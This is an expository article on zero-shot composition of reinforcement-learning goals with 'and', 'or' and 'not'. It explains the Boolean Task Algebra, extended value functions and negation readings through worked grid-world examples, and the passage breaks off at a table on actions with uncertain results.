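# Zero-shot composition of goals with "and", "or" and "not"

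## What "and", "or" and "not" can ask of an agent

Zero-shot composition of goals is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (such as a robot or a program that plays a video game) learns from rewards which actions to take. The agent first learns to reach a few simple goals. Then it gets a new goal that combines them with "and", "or" or "not", and has to reach it without further training. Training an agent separately on every combination soon becomes impractical, because six goals allow 64 different sets of acceptable outcomes and each extra goal doubles the number.

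A robot arm that can fetch each of several tools by name has every movement it needs to follow the instruction "Give me a tool, except the knife", but it may still fail. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a similar instruction on a physical arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials when told "Hand me the spoon", but in only 17 of 50 when told to hand over a piece of tableware other than the knife, even though the spoon would have been a correct choice.

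The vocabulary for such cases comes from the standard setup of reinforcement learning, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a loop. A state is the situation the agent is in: the position of the arm, and where the spoon and the knife lie. An action is something the agent can do next. After each action the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures how useful the step was, and the agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A value function gives the total future reward that the agent can expect from a state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it, for a policy π and a starting state $s_0$, as

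$$V_{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

where R is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the expectation averages over whatever chance there is in the policy and the environment. A close relative, Q(s, a), gives the total for taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent with an accurate Q for the best policy can act well simply by taking the action with the highest Q in each state.

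All of this assumes one fixed reward. A goal-conditioned agent takes the goal as an extra input, so one network can pursue different goals, such as handing over the spoon or the fork. In Murphy's diagram of such an agent, the policy picks the next action based on the current goal, and the reward comes from comparing the agent's internal state with that goal. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version, in which each task corresponds to one goal state. This causes the trouble with the knife. An agent that accepts one goal state at a time can take "the spoon is in the person's hand" as input, because that is roughly a single state, but not "a tool other than the knife is in the person's hand", which covers several.

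A zero-shot test gives the agent a goal that it never trained on and allows no further learning. Di Ventura and colleagues also rule out explicit planning and any substantial computation at test time. They argue that planning, like further training, can produce behaviour that the agent had not already stored. Work on composing goals generally uses a looser standard. In *Skill Machines*, for instance, Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) let their system plan over the steps of a formula before it acts, and call the result zero-shot because the agent learns nothing new.

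### Goals as sets of end states

The clearest way to define a composed goal is to list the end states that count as success. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, treat a task as its set of goals. "And" is then the intersection of two goal sets, "or" is their union, and "not" is the complement, meaning every goal in the full list that the set leaves out. The Boolean Task Algebra comes from Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, and has its own section below.

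In a blog post on that framework, Nangue Tasse uses a small video game with six objects to collect: a circle and a square in each of beige, blue and purple. The table below lists the goal sets for four instructions. The last column is for a hypothetical agent that acts on only one word of the instruction, "blue" or "square", and picks at random among the objects that fit it.

| Instruction | Objects that count as success | Word the careless agent acts on | How often it succeeds |
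|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and square | Blue square | "blue" | Half the time |
| Blue or square | Blue circle and all three squares | "blue" | Always |
| Blue but not square | Blue circle | "blue" | Half the time |
| Not square | All three circles | "square" | Never |

An agent can satisfy an "or" goal without being able to handle both conditions. "Or" leaves it a choice, and under the usual rewards, where every step carries a small penalty, the best choice is the acceptable object it can reach in the fewest steps. If it collects only blue objects when told "blue or square", a tester has no evidence that the word "square" had any effect. "Not" on its own is at the other extreme, because an agent that ignores the word does the exact opposite of what the person wanted.

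"Not" also differs from the other two operators because it doesn't specify which results are acceptable. "The spoon" names what a robot should look for, but "not the knife" names only what it should leave alone. The robot has to get the set of acceptable results from the scene in front of it or from a list of goals it learned in training. This set changes with the surroundings. Adding a triangle to the six-object game, for example, enlarges the set for "not square". In "a tool, except the knife", the word "tool" specifies the set from which the knife is excluded, so the full formula is "tool and not knife".

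How much choice an exclusion leaves depends on the instruction. Li and colleagues listed the acceptable results for thirteen exclusion instructions in simulation. "Place any food except the chips on the plate" has two, the fries and the hamburger. Eleven of the thirteen have only one. For example, the drink that is not red is the green one, and the cup that is not full is the empty one. Their instruction to clear the table and put everything into the cabinet except the diamond leaves the robot no choice among objects, since every other item must go in and the diamond must stay out.

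### Two readings of "and"

In English, "and" can express two different requests. *Skill Machines* gives an example of each: pick up an object that is both blue and a box, or pick up a blue object and then a box. The first requires one end state that satisfies both goals. In the second, the agent achieves the goals in turn, and no single object has to satisfy both.

In the six-object game, an agent that collects the blue circle and then the beige square has done "blue, then square" but failed at "blue and square". No object is both blue and purple, so "blue and purple" is impossible as a single-end-state task. The agent can still easily collect a blue object and then a purple one.

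Goal sets capture only the reading of "and" in which a single end state satisfies both goals. The sequential reading requires a record of what the agent has already done, because the right action depends on whether it has collected the blue object, even if it stands in the same place. Order also matters, since "blue, then square" and "square, then blue" are different tasks, whereas an intersection is the same in either order. Researchers who want the sequential reading usually use linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language that adds operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until" to "and", "or" and "not".

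### Three readings of "not"

"Not" has at least three readings. The complement reading, used in the table, is to reach any goal other than x. The avoidance reading is never to pass through x on the way. Under the reversal reading, the agent is penalized for what used to earn reward. In chess, a player who takes "don't win" as a complement can be content with a draw, while a player who takes it as a reversal tries to lose.

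A map of six squares is enough to show that the three call for different paths.

```
start   knife   spoon
  .       .       .
```

The agent starts at the top left and can move up, down, left or right. The knife and the spoon are the only goals, and a goal counts only if the agent chooses to stop on its square. (This rule comes from a grid world in which Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested their framework, where the agent has a separate "stay" action for stopping.) Each move gives a reward of -0.1. In the task "knife", stopping at the knife gives 1 and stopping at the spoon gives -1, so the best plan is to step right and stop, for a total reward of 0.9.

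Now negate the task. For the complement, Nangue Tasse and colleagues compute the new reward by adding the highest and the lowest reward that any task gives at that point, and subtracting the old one:

$$r_{\text{not } M}(s,a) = r_{\max}(s,a) + r_{\min}(s,a) - r_M(s,a)$$

This swaps the rewards of 1 and −1 at the two goals, so the agent should now stop at the spoon. An ordinary move has a reward of −0.1 in every task, and the formula gives −0.1 again. The best path is therefore right, right, stop, which passes over the knife and earns a total of 0.8.

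Avoidance forbids that path, so the agent has to go down, right, right and up before it stops at the spoon. The detour takes two more moves and lowers the total reward by 0.2, to 0.6, so an agent that maximises the complement reward has no reason to take it.

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, define a "NOT gate" that reverses a task by flipping the sign of every reward, including the ones along the way. Each move now earns 0.1. With a limit of 50 steps, an agent earns the most, 5.9, by wandering for 49 steps, over the knife or around it, and stopping at the spoon on the last. It does deliver the spoon, but it delays for as long as the rules allow, which is not what people mean by "not the knife".

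Flipping the sign of a stored value function does not solve the reversed task either. Adamczyk and colleagues prove only that the best value on the reversed task is at least −Q. This bound holds because −Q is what an agent would collect on the reversed task if it kept acting optimally for the original one. Here, that agent would walk to the knife and stop, collecting −0.9, well below the best value of 5.9.

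Complement and avoidance can lead to the same behaviour, depending on how the environment treats contact. If the episode ended as soon as the agent touched any goal, the short path would end at the knife, so an agent pursuing the complement would also have to take the detour. Success in that environment would not show which reading the agent had followed.

The difference matters in practice when the forbidden thing does not end the episode. A running example in *Skill Machines* is the instruction to navigate to a button and then to a cylinder while never entering blue regions. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that skills learned only for reaching the button or the cylinder will cross a blue region whenever one lies on the path. The agent has to satisfy "not blue" both on arrival and at every step before it, and ordinary goal-reaching skills contain no information about whether the condition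 holds along the way.

Everyday instructions rarely specify which "not" is meant. "A tool, except the knife" is most naturally a complement, and few people would object if the robot pushed the knife aside to reach the spoon. "Bring the spoon and don't touch the knife" is avoidance. The formal definition of success in Li and colleagues covers both, since it requires the robot to complete the task and respect the exclusion throughout the movement. But their instruction pairs mostly test the complement, treating handing over the spoon as the opposite of handing over the knife.

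### What would count as an internal goal algebra

Suppose an agent does the right thing on every test formula, even though the formulas arrange "and", "or" and "not" in ways it never saw in training. One appealing explanation is that the agent has an internal goal algebra, meaning separate, reusable representations of goals and of the operators on them, which cause its behaviour on new formulas.

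In that definition, "separate and reusable" means that the robot represents "knife" the same way in "bring the knife" and "anything but the knife", and represents "not" the same way for knives and for socks. "Causal" means that the robot's behavior depends on these representations. If someone disabled "not" inside the network but left "knife" alone, a robot told "anything but the knife" should start to fetch the knife. Finding a pattern in the network that is active whenever the instruction contains a negation would not be enough, because the robot's movements might depend on something else.

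Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent is composing goals, because different formulas can name the same set. In the six-object game, "not square" and "circle" pick out the same three objects, so an agent that has learned to collect circles when given "not square" behaves exactly like one that negates "square". At least four rival explanations could fit the same correct behaviour.

- A formula processor outside the network: ordinary code, or a second model, works out the formula and passes the agent a plain goal.
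- A table of how to reach each goal, from which the agent needs only the right entries.
- Memorised sets of alternatives, such as "green" for "not red".
- A shortcut in the test scene, where some visual cue gives the right object away.

The first question for the evidence is whether correct behaviour on new goal formulas shows that the agent has an internal algebra of goals, or whether one of these rival explanations accounts for it equally well. The second is why goals with "not" or "except" fail so often, even in agents that can reach every acceptable alternative when someone names it. The negation may get lost between the instruction and the movement. The agent may also misread the negation, carrying out a complement while the tester scores avoidance. Or it may register the exclusion correctly but have no target, because nobody has told it what to fetch instead.

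## Proofs that composed value functions can be exactly right

An agent that has learned two tasks perfectly may still lack the information it needs to solve their combination. Ordinary value functions contain enough information for "or", but too little for "and" and "not". In 2020, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman proved that composing a richer kind of value function gives exact results for all three operators.

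A building has four rooms with a goal in the middle of each, at the top left (TL), top right (TR), bottom left (BL) and bottom right (BR). The agent is 6, 3, 4 and 8 steps from these goals, respectively. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, stopping at a desired goal gives 2, and stopping at any other goal gives −0.1. (Nangue Tasse and colleagues use this layout and these rewards in a grid world; only the distances are new.) The agent has learned the tasks "top", which TL and TR satisfy, and "left", which TL and BL satisfy. Its best plan for "top" is to walk to TR, for a total reward of 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. Its best plan for "left" is to walk to BL, for a total of 1.6. Ordinary value functions store only these two totals for the agent's current square.

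### "Or" needs only the larger value

The value of "top or left" is the larger of the two, 1.7. Every plan ends at a single goal, and a goal that satisfies "top or left" satisfies one of the two tasks, so the best plan for the combination is the best plan for one of its parts. The same reasoning applies to each action, so the agent looks up the two Q values of every action, keeps the larger one, and takes the action with the highest remaining value.

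Researchers reached this result indirectly, through agents that act partly at random. The value of a state equals the reward of the best next action plus the value of the state it leads to. This relation, the Bellman equation, contains a maximum over actions, so one can't add two solutions to get a third. Todorov (2009), in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, described a class of control problems in which the equation becomes linear once one exponentiates the values, and solutions of a linear equation can be added. An engineer can therefore mix existing controllers into an optimal controller for a new task, weighting each by how much progress it is making towards its own goal and by how well that goal fits the new task. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018) point out in *Will it Blend?* that this line of work had covered only problems small enough to write out as a table, with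 dynamics known in advance.

Van Niekerk and colleagues carried the idea over to entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, in which the agent pays a penalty for departing from a reference policy, for instance one that picks actions uniformly at random. A number τ, the temperature, sets the size of the penalty. The best policy under this scheme is never fully predictable. Even where one action leads straight to the goal and the only other action wastes a step, the best policy wastes the step now and then, because perfect consistency would cost more. The rule for "or" is

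$$Q_{\text{or}}(s,a) = \tau \log \sum_k w_k \exp\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $Q_k$ is the stored function for task k, and the weights $w_k$ are non-negative and sum to 1.

The proof uses Todorov's trick of replacing Q with Z = exp(Q/τ), which makes the Bellman equation linear when actions have deterministic results. In this equation, Z equals the average of Z over the actions available next, multiplied by a fixed factor that depends on the step's reward. If the tasks differ only in their rewards at the goals, they share this equation and differ only in the values of Z at the goals. A weighted sum of their solutions is then also a solution, and its values at the goals are the same weighted sum of theirs. Taking the logarithm gives the rule.

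The result is exact, but it requires the composed task's goal rewards to follow the same formula, which makes the "or" slightly unusual. With τ = 1 and equal weights, TL still has a reward of 2 because both tasks reward it, but TR, which only one task rewards, has a reward of 1.42. In a plain "or", both would have a reward of 2. The difference shrinks as the temperature falls. At τ = 0.1, TR has a reward of 1.93, and in the limit the weights no longer matter and the formula becomes a simple maximum. This is how van Niekerk and colleagues get from the randomised agent back to ordinary reinforcement learning. The published version, *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), gives both results under the assumption that the dynamics are deterministic, so an action taken in a given state always has the same result.

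An older technique, generalised policy improvement, also takes the maximum of stored values, but it guarantees only that the new policy is at least as good as each of the old ones. Van Niekerk and colleagues proved that, for tasks that differ only at their goals, the maximum is the best possible value.

### Averages solve a different task from "and"

"And" is harder because a plan that is best for "top" may end in a room that fails "left", as it does here. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) proposed an approximation that averages the two reward functions and acts on the average of the two Q functions. They argued that robots need "and" far more than "or", because an arm must both reach its target and avoid the obstacle.

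Haarnoja and colleagues tested composition on a real robot arm. One policy had learned to stack Lego blocks, and another to avoid a fixed obstacle while moving towards the target block. They ran each policy and the combination of the two ten times with the obstacle in place. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked the blocks in three runs. The avoidance policy never stacked them. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten runs. In a simulated task, an arm had learned separately to push a cylinder to a line on the left and to a line at the bottom. Averaging the two skills left the cylinder 0.11 from the corner where the lines meet, as close as a policy trained directly on that corner.

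Both experiments combine skills that are compatible. A policy rewarded only for the cylinder's horizontal position can leave it at any vertical position, and an arm can reach a block by many paths that miss an obstacle. Haarnoja and colleagues formalized the role of this compatibility. They proved that the averaged value is never lower than the true best value for the averaged reward, and that the overestimate has a bound that depends on how much the two policies' actions differ along the way. If two policies choose actions without randomness and are not identical, the measured difference is infinite, so the bound places no limit on the overestimate.

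In the four rooms, the two policies differ. The average of the stored values is 1.65, which the agent could get only by ending at TR and BL at once. The averaged reward is 2 at TL, 0.95 at either TR or BL, and −0.1 at BR. After the penalty for walking, the agent can get at most 1.4, by ending at TL.

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, found a way to remove the overshoot. They proved that

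$$Q_b^*(s,a) = b\,Q_1(s,a) + (1-b)\,Q_2(s,a) - C_b(s,a)$$

where b is the weight on the first task and $C_b$ is a correction that adds up the disagreement between the two policies over all later steps. The agent can learn the correction from the experience it gathered on the original tasks, without ever trying the combined one. It does have to learn it, though, and the difficulty grows considerably with more than two tasks. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, extended the correction from weighted averages to arbitrary functions of the rewards. Again the exact answer requires one more learned function for the new combination.

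Even a perfect correction solves the wrong problem when the person meant "and". The averaged task gives a reward of 0.95 for TR, which isn't on the left. In the example this does no harm, because TL still has the higher value, 1.4 to 0.65. But if TL were 14 steps away, its value would be 0.6, and an agent that solved the averaged task without any error would walk to TR and stop. Nangue Tasse and colleagues make the same point with a plane on which one task rewards the left side and the other the bottom. The average gives some reward at every point on either side, while "left and bottom" should reward only the corner.

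In the blog post on the six-object game, Nangue Tasse shows another defect of averaging ordinary value functions. An agent told to collect a blue square gets stuck between a blue circle and a beige square if it acts on the average of the values for "blue" and "square". A step towards the circle raises the value for "blue" by 0.1 and lowers the value for "square" by 0.1, so the average stays the same and the agent has no reason to prefer that step to turning back.

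### What ordinary value functions leave out

Nangue Tasse's post shows that no cleverer operator than the average would work, and moving one goal in the four rooms illustrates why. If TL is 10 steps away instead of 6, the stored values for "top" and "left" remain 1.7 and 1.6, because the agent still prefers TR for "top" and BL for "left". But the correct value of "top and left" drops from 1.4 to 1.0. A rule that takes in only the two stored values would give the same answer in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

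The same gap affects "not". If the agent applies the complement rule from the knife example to ordinary values, it adds the value of the task in which every goal is desired (1.7, at TR) to that of the task in which none is (−0.4, also at TR), then subtracts the value of "top" (1.7, at TR). The result is −0.4, but the best value for "not top" is 1.6, at BL. All three values used in the calculation are for TR, because it is the nearest goal, whereas the value of "not top" depends on the bottom row.

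The agent has no record of how well it could reach goals that it has no reason to visit in the current task. The extended value function adds this record.

### The Boolean Task Algebra

Nangue Tasse and colleagues put three conditions on the tasks. The tasks must share the same states, actions and deterministic dynamics. Their rewards may differ only at the goals, so a step down a corridor earns the same reward whichever goal the agent is looking for. And each goal must give one of only two rewards, a higher one if it is desired in that task and a lower one if not.

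Under the second condition, the proof covers only one meaning of "not", the complement. It excludes avoidance, because a task that penalizes the agent for stepping over the knife on its way to the spoon has different rewards along the route. It also excludes reversal, which changes the reward for each step. The proof doesn't cover the obstacle that Haarnoja and colleagues put in front of their robot arm either.

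On such tasks the operators work on rewards. "Or" gives each goal the larger of its two rewards, "and" gives it the smaller, and "not" swaps the high and low rewards by the subtraction described earlier. Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that tasks combined in this way form a Boolean algebra, so they follow the same laws as unions, intersections and complements of sets. For instance, the order of the parts doesn't matter. "Top and not top" is the empty task, in which no goal is desired, and "top or not top" is the universal task, in which every goal is.

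These laws only concern what the tasks are. To solve a combined task without learning, the agent needs values that obey the same rules, and for this Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed the reward used in training. The agent now pursues one goal g at a time, under the extended reward

$$\bar r(s,g,a) = \begin{cases} \bar r_{\text{MIN}} & \text{if } s \text{ is a goal other than } g \\ r(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

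The number $\bar r_{\text{MIN}}$ is a large penalty for ending at the wrong goal. Without it, an agent practising reaching TL during the task "top" would earn more by stopping at TR (1.7 against 1.4), so it would store TR's value as the value of TL.

How large must the penalty be? Nangue Tasse and colleagues require

$$\bar r_{\text{MIN}} \leq \min\{r_{\text{MIN}},\ (r_{\text{MIN}} - r_{\text{MAX}})\,D\}$$

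where $r_{\text{MIN}}$ and $r_{\text{MAX}}$ are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards, and D, the diameter, is the number of steps between the two states that lie furthest apart. In a building with a diameter of 20, the penalty would be (−0.1 − 2) × 20 = −42. In practice, they add, a programmer can use the lowest number that the computer can store.

The extended value function $\bar Q(s,g,a)$ is the total extended reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then heads for goal $g$ as well as it can. Kaelbling introduced a similar function in 1993 that also covers every goal but stores only distances. $\bar Q$ includes the current task's reward for reaching the goal, so its value is high for a goal that is close and desired, and low for one that is close and undesired.

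### Working through "top and left" and "top and not left"

The composition rules copy the rules for rewards, goal by goal:

$$\bar Q_{1 \text{ or } 2} = \max\{\bar Q_1, \bar Q_2\} \qquad \bar Q_{1 \text{ and } 2} = \min\{\bar Q_1, \bar Q_2\} \qquad \bar Q_{\text{not } 1} = \bar Q_{\text{universal}} + \bar Q_{\text{empty}} - \bar Q_1$$

In the four rooms, the extended values for "top" and "left" at the agent's square are as follows. Each is the reward at the goal minus 0.1 per step.

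| Goal | Steps | "Top" | "Left" | "Top and left" (the smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL | 6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| TR | 3 | 1.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| BL | 4 | −0.5 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| BR | 8 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The agent then picks the goal with the highest value in the last column, which is TL at 1.4. TL was not the best goal in either original task, but it has the highest minimum because each of the other rooms has a low value in at least one column. To choose a movement, the agent does the same calculation for every possible first step and takes the step with the best result.

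"Top and not left" also requires negation, for which the agent needs the values for the universal task, where every goal gives a reward of 2, and for the empty task, where every goal gives a reward of −0.1.

| Goal | Universal | Empty | "Left" | "Not left" | "Top" | "Top and not left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL | 1.4 | −0.7 | 1.4 | −0.7 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| TR | 1.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
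| BL | 1.6 | −0.5 | 1.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| BR | 1.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 1.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

For BL, "not left" comes to 1.6 − 0.5 − 1.6 = −0.5, and for BR to 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.2. Taking the minimum with "top" leaves TR as the only goal with a positive value, so the agent goes there. This is correct, but it is a poor test, because the agent also walks to TR from this square when told only "top", so an agent that ignored "and not left" would pass. "Top and left" is a better test, because an agent that ignored either word would end up in the wrong room.

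A stronger example is "neither top nor left", which leaves only BR, a room where the reward was −0.1 in both training tasks. BR's value is 1.2 for both "not top" and "not left", and the minimum of the two columns is negative for every other room, so the agent walks eight steps to a goal that neither task had positively rewarded. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note the same thing about their version of this task. The agent can do this because it recorded how to reach BR during training anyway.

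"Optimal" in these proofs means earning the highest total reward, which usually but not always requires ending at a goal that satisfies the formula. If TL were 25 steps away, going there for "top and left" would be worth −0.5, slightly less than the −0.4 for stopping at TR, so the best policy would be to stop in the wrong room. A tester who counts successes would record a failure, even though the composed values are exactly right. An impossible formula such as "top and not top" also sends the agent to TR, because stopping there ends the step penalties soonest. To make reward and success agree, a designer has to set the reward for a desired goal high enough to outweigh the step penalties on the longest path.

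### Why the rules are exact

The proof rests on the fact that the best route to a given goal is the same in every task. By the second condition all steps cost the same, so tasks could disagree about the route to g only if ending somewhere else were sometimes better. The penalty prevents this. Suppose an agent ended at a wrong goal after at most D steps. It could have collected at most $r_{\text{MAX}}$ on each of them before paying the penalty, which leaves a total of no more than $D\,r_{\text{MIN}}$. The shortest route to g also takes at most D steps, and even if every one of them earned the minimum, the total would be no lower. (If the agent can't reach g at all, the extended rewards it can collect are identical in all tasks, and there is nothing to disagree about.)

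It follows that every extended value splits into two parts:

$$\bar Q_M(s,g,a) = G(s,g,a) + r_M(g)$$

G is the sum of rewards on the way to g, and it doesn't depend on the task. The other term, $r_M(g)$, is the reward for reaching g in task M. For TL in the four rooms, G is −0.6 and $r_M(g)$ is 2 or −0.1, depending on the task.

The operators now affect only the payment. For "or",

$$\max\{G + r_1,\ G + r_2\} = G + \max\{r_1, r_2\}$$

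and the right-hand side is the extended value of the task "1 or 2". The same step with the minimum gives "and". For "not",

$$(G + r_{\text{universal}}) + (G + r_{\text{empty}}) - (G + r_M) = G + (r_{\text{universal}} + r_{\text{empty}} - r_M)$$

The rule for "not" adds the value functions of the universal and empty tasks, then subtracts that of the task being negated. Each of the three contains G, so the subtraction leaves one G and the penalty for walking is unchanged. The rule needs the universal and empty tasks because changing the sign of a single value function would also change the sign of G.

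In algebra, a map that preserves operators in this way is called a homomorphism. Combining the tasks and then solving the result gives the same extended values as solving the tasks and then combining the solutions. Each rule outputs another exact extended value function, which the agent can feed into the next rule, so the guarantee holds for formulas of any length.

To act, the agent must convert extended values to ordinary ones. The task "top and left" is equivalent to "reach TL, TR, BL or BR", with a different reward for each. Van Niekerk and colleagues had already proved that the maximum solves such "or" tasks, so the task's ordinary Q value is the highest extended value over all goals. The guarantee can fail in a random environment, because splitting values into a part for the route and a part for the final reward depends on deterministic dynamics.

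The operators in this system are a maximum, a minimum and a subtraction, which a programmer applies to the outputs of the learned functions. The theorem proves that an algebra of goals exists over those outputs, but the agent didn't learn any of the operators. Nothing inside it has to represent "not", which is relevant to why "not" fails in other systems. If the agent solves every formula in a test, two of the alternatives to an internal goal algebra are true of it: it has a formula processor outside the network, and a table of how to reach each goal.

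The proof treats "not" the same way as "and". The universal task contains a value for every goal on the list, so the agent doesn't have to guess what remains once "left" is excluded. Negation therefore poses no special mathematical difficulty for an agent that has a complete list of goals and accurate values for each. When a robot fails on "anything but the knife", one of the setup's assumptions must be wrong, such as that the list is complete or that the English sentence was translated correctly into a formula.

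### How two tasks become sixteen

With n base tasks, the tasks the agent learns in advance, it can express up to $2^{2^n}$ tasks. The double exponent comes from counting twice. Each goal gets a label that records which base tasks desire it. For "top" and "left" there are four possible labels:

| Goal | "Top" | "Left" | Formula that picks out this goal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL | yes | yes | top and left |
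| TR | yes | no | top and not left |
| BL | no | yes | left and not top |
| BR | no | no | not top and not left |

In general, n yes-or-no answers allow $2^n$ labels. A composed task specifies, for each label, whether goals with that label count as success. These $2^n$ independent yes-or-no choices give $2^{2^n}$ possible tasks. Two base tasks give 16, three give 256, and five give more than four billion.

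The last column of the table also gives a formula for any set of goals, because the formulas of the set's members can be joined with "or". The set of TL and BR, for example, is "(top and left) or (not top and not left)". Nangue Tasse used this method to write out all 64 tasks of the six-object game. Most of these formulas need "not". Without it, "top" and "left" yield only four of the sixteen tasks: the two themselves, "top and left" and "top or left". With "or" as the only operator, as in the work of van Niekerk and colleagues, n base tasks give $2^n − 1$ combinations, which is three for "top" and "left".

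The number of distinct tasks is at most $2^{2^n}$, and it can be smaller. The six-object game has three base tasks, "purple", "blue" and "square", and so eight possible labels. Two of these go unused because no object is both purple and blue, which leaves 64 distinct tasks instead of 256. Once the agent has values for all six objects, each task only marks every object as wanted or unwanted. The number of tasks therefore measures how many instructions the agent can accept, but is a poor measure of how much it had to learn.

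The same count gives the minimum number of base tasks for a given number of goals. Each goal needs its own label, and ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 labels, so a world with a thousand goals needs ten base tasks. With "or" alone, it would need a thousand, one for each goal.

### Goals that are only partly acceptable

The condition that allows only two payments matters for the laws of the algebra, but the proof that composed values are exact doesn't use it. Suppose that, in the task "top", TL pays 2 but TR pays only 1, because the person would accept TR without being happy about it. The rule for "not" then gives TR a payment of 2 − 0.1 − 1 = 0.9. "Top and not top" also pays 0.9 at TR, where a Boolean algebra would require −0.1, and "top or not top" pays 1 there instead of 2. The composed value functions are still exactly right for these tasks. With a payment of 0.9 and three steps to walk,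 TR's value for "not top" is 0.6, which is also the result of subtracting the extended values.

Tasks with graded rewards form a lattice, a structure more general than a Boolean algebra, in which any two elements have a smallest element above both and a largest element below both. For two tasks, the first is their "or", which takes the larger reward at each goal, and the second is their "and", which takes the smaller. Nangue Tasse's master's thesis, *A task algebra for agents in reinforcement learning* (2020), treats Boolean algebras as a special case of lattices of tasks. *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning*, a later article in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research by the same three researchers as the 2020 paper, builds the theory on lattices from the start. It proves that an agent can solve composite tasks in a lattice with no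 further learning, and its experiments include a continuous-control task as well as the video game.

The article also renames the extended value function the "world value function". In *World Value Functions* (2022), the three researchers describe it as knowledge of how to solve one task and any other goal-reaching task in the same world.

The wider theory allows preferences among goals, but "not" then loses some of its everyday meaning. In a Boolean algebra, negation makes every acceptable goal unacceptable. With graded rewards, it only reverses the order of preference, so a goal halfway up the scale stays about halfway up. The reward at TR is 1 for "top" and 0.9 for "not top", so if the other three goals were far enough away, the agent would choose TR for both.

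## Limits of the proofs and what the agent has to learn

In the tables for the four rooms, the "top" column matches the universal task for TL (1.4) and TR (1.7), and the empty task for BL (−0.5) and BR (−0.9). Each value in the "left" column also matches one of those two tasks, as does each value in every column that the algebra produces from "top" and "left".

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proved in 2026 that this happens in every deterministic world that meets the conditions of the Boolean Task Algebra. They credit the observation to Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, who noted in *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* (2022) that an optimal extended value function can take only two forms. The result makes the base tasks redundant, which changes what the original theorems imply about learning.

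### Two learned functions are enough

A slice is the part of an extended value function that concerns one goal. It holds the value of every action in every state for an agent that is heading for that goal. The lemma is that each slice of any task M comes from one of two places:

$$\bar Q_M(s,g,a) = \begin{cases} \bar Q_{\text{universal}}(s,g,a) & \text{if } g \text{ is desired in } M \\ \bar Q_{\text{empty}}(s,g,a) & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

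The proof follows in one step from the split into route and reward, $\bar Q_M = G + r_M(g)$. G is the same in every task, and $r_M(g)$ is either the high reward or the low one. If g is a desired goal in M, M gives the same reward for g as the universal task does, so the two tasks have equal sums for g. Otherwise, M's reward and sum for g match those of the empty task. When the agent can't reach g, the universal and empty tasks have the same slice for g anyway.

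Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof then match each task with its set of desired goals, and every set of goals belongs to exactly one task. The matching also preserves "and", "or" and "not", so it is an isomorphism, which means the algebra of tasks and the algebra of goal subsets have the same structure.

The agent can therefore do the logic first and then look up the values. For "top and not left", it starts with {TL, TR} and removes everything in {TL, BL}, which leaves {TR}. It takes the slice for TR from the universal task and the slices for the other three from the empty task. The values are −0.7, 1.7, −0.5 and −0.9, the same column that the minimum and the subtraction gave before. This method gets them without any arithmetic on value functions.

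A world with a thousand goals now needs two functions instead of twelve (ten for the base tasks and two for the universal and empty tasks). Any two tasks that divide the goals between them will do, not just the universal and empty tasks. For example, "top" and "bottom" together contain a desired and an undesired slice for every room. If the agent can reach every goal and knows the two rewards, one function is enough in principle, because the two slices for a goal differ by a constant (2.1 in the four rooms).

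The agent still has a lot to learn, because each function has a slice for every goal. A thousand goals require a thousand slices, and the lemma only removes the duplicates. But the agent only has to learn how to reach individual goals. The tasks "top and not left" and "left or not top" differ only in their lists of goals, which ordinary code can work out before the agent moves.

An agent that trains on the base task "top" also learns from the rewards which rooms count as "top". If it trains only on the universal and empty tasks, somebody has to supply the set {TL, TR} and a complete list of goals to subtract it from.

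The lookup also works only if there are just two possible rewards. If "top" gives a reward of 1 for TR instead of 2, the value for TR is 0.7, which appears in neither the universal nor the empty column. The lattice theory of Nangue Tasse and colleagues allows such tasks. The route part G is still the same for all of them, so an agent that knows G can add the right reward for each goal. But it then needs a list of rewards instead of a list of goals.

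### When actions have uncertain results

Suppose an agent has one move and three actions to choose from. A desired goal pays 1 and anything else pays 0.

| Action | Chance of reaching g1 | Chance of reaching g2 | Chance of satisfying "g1 or g2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

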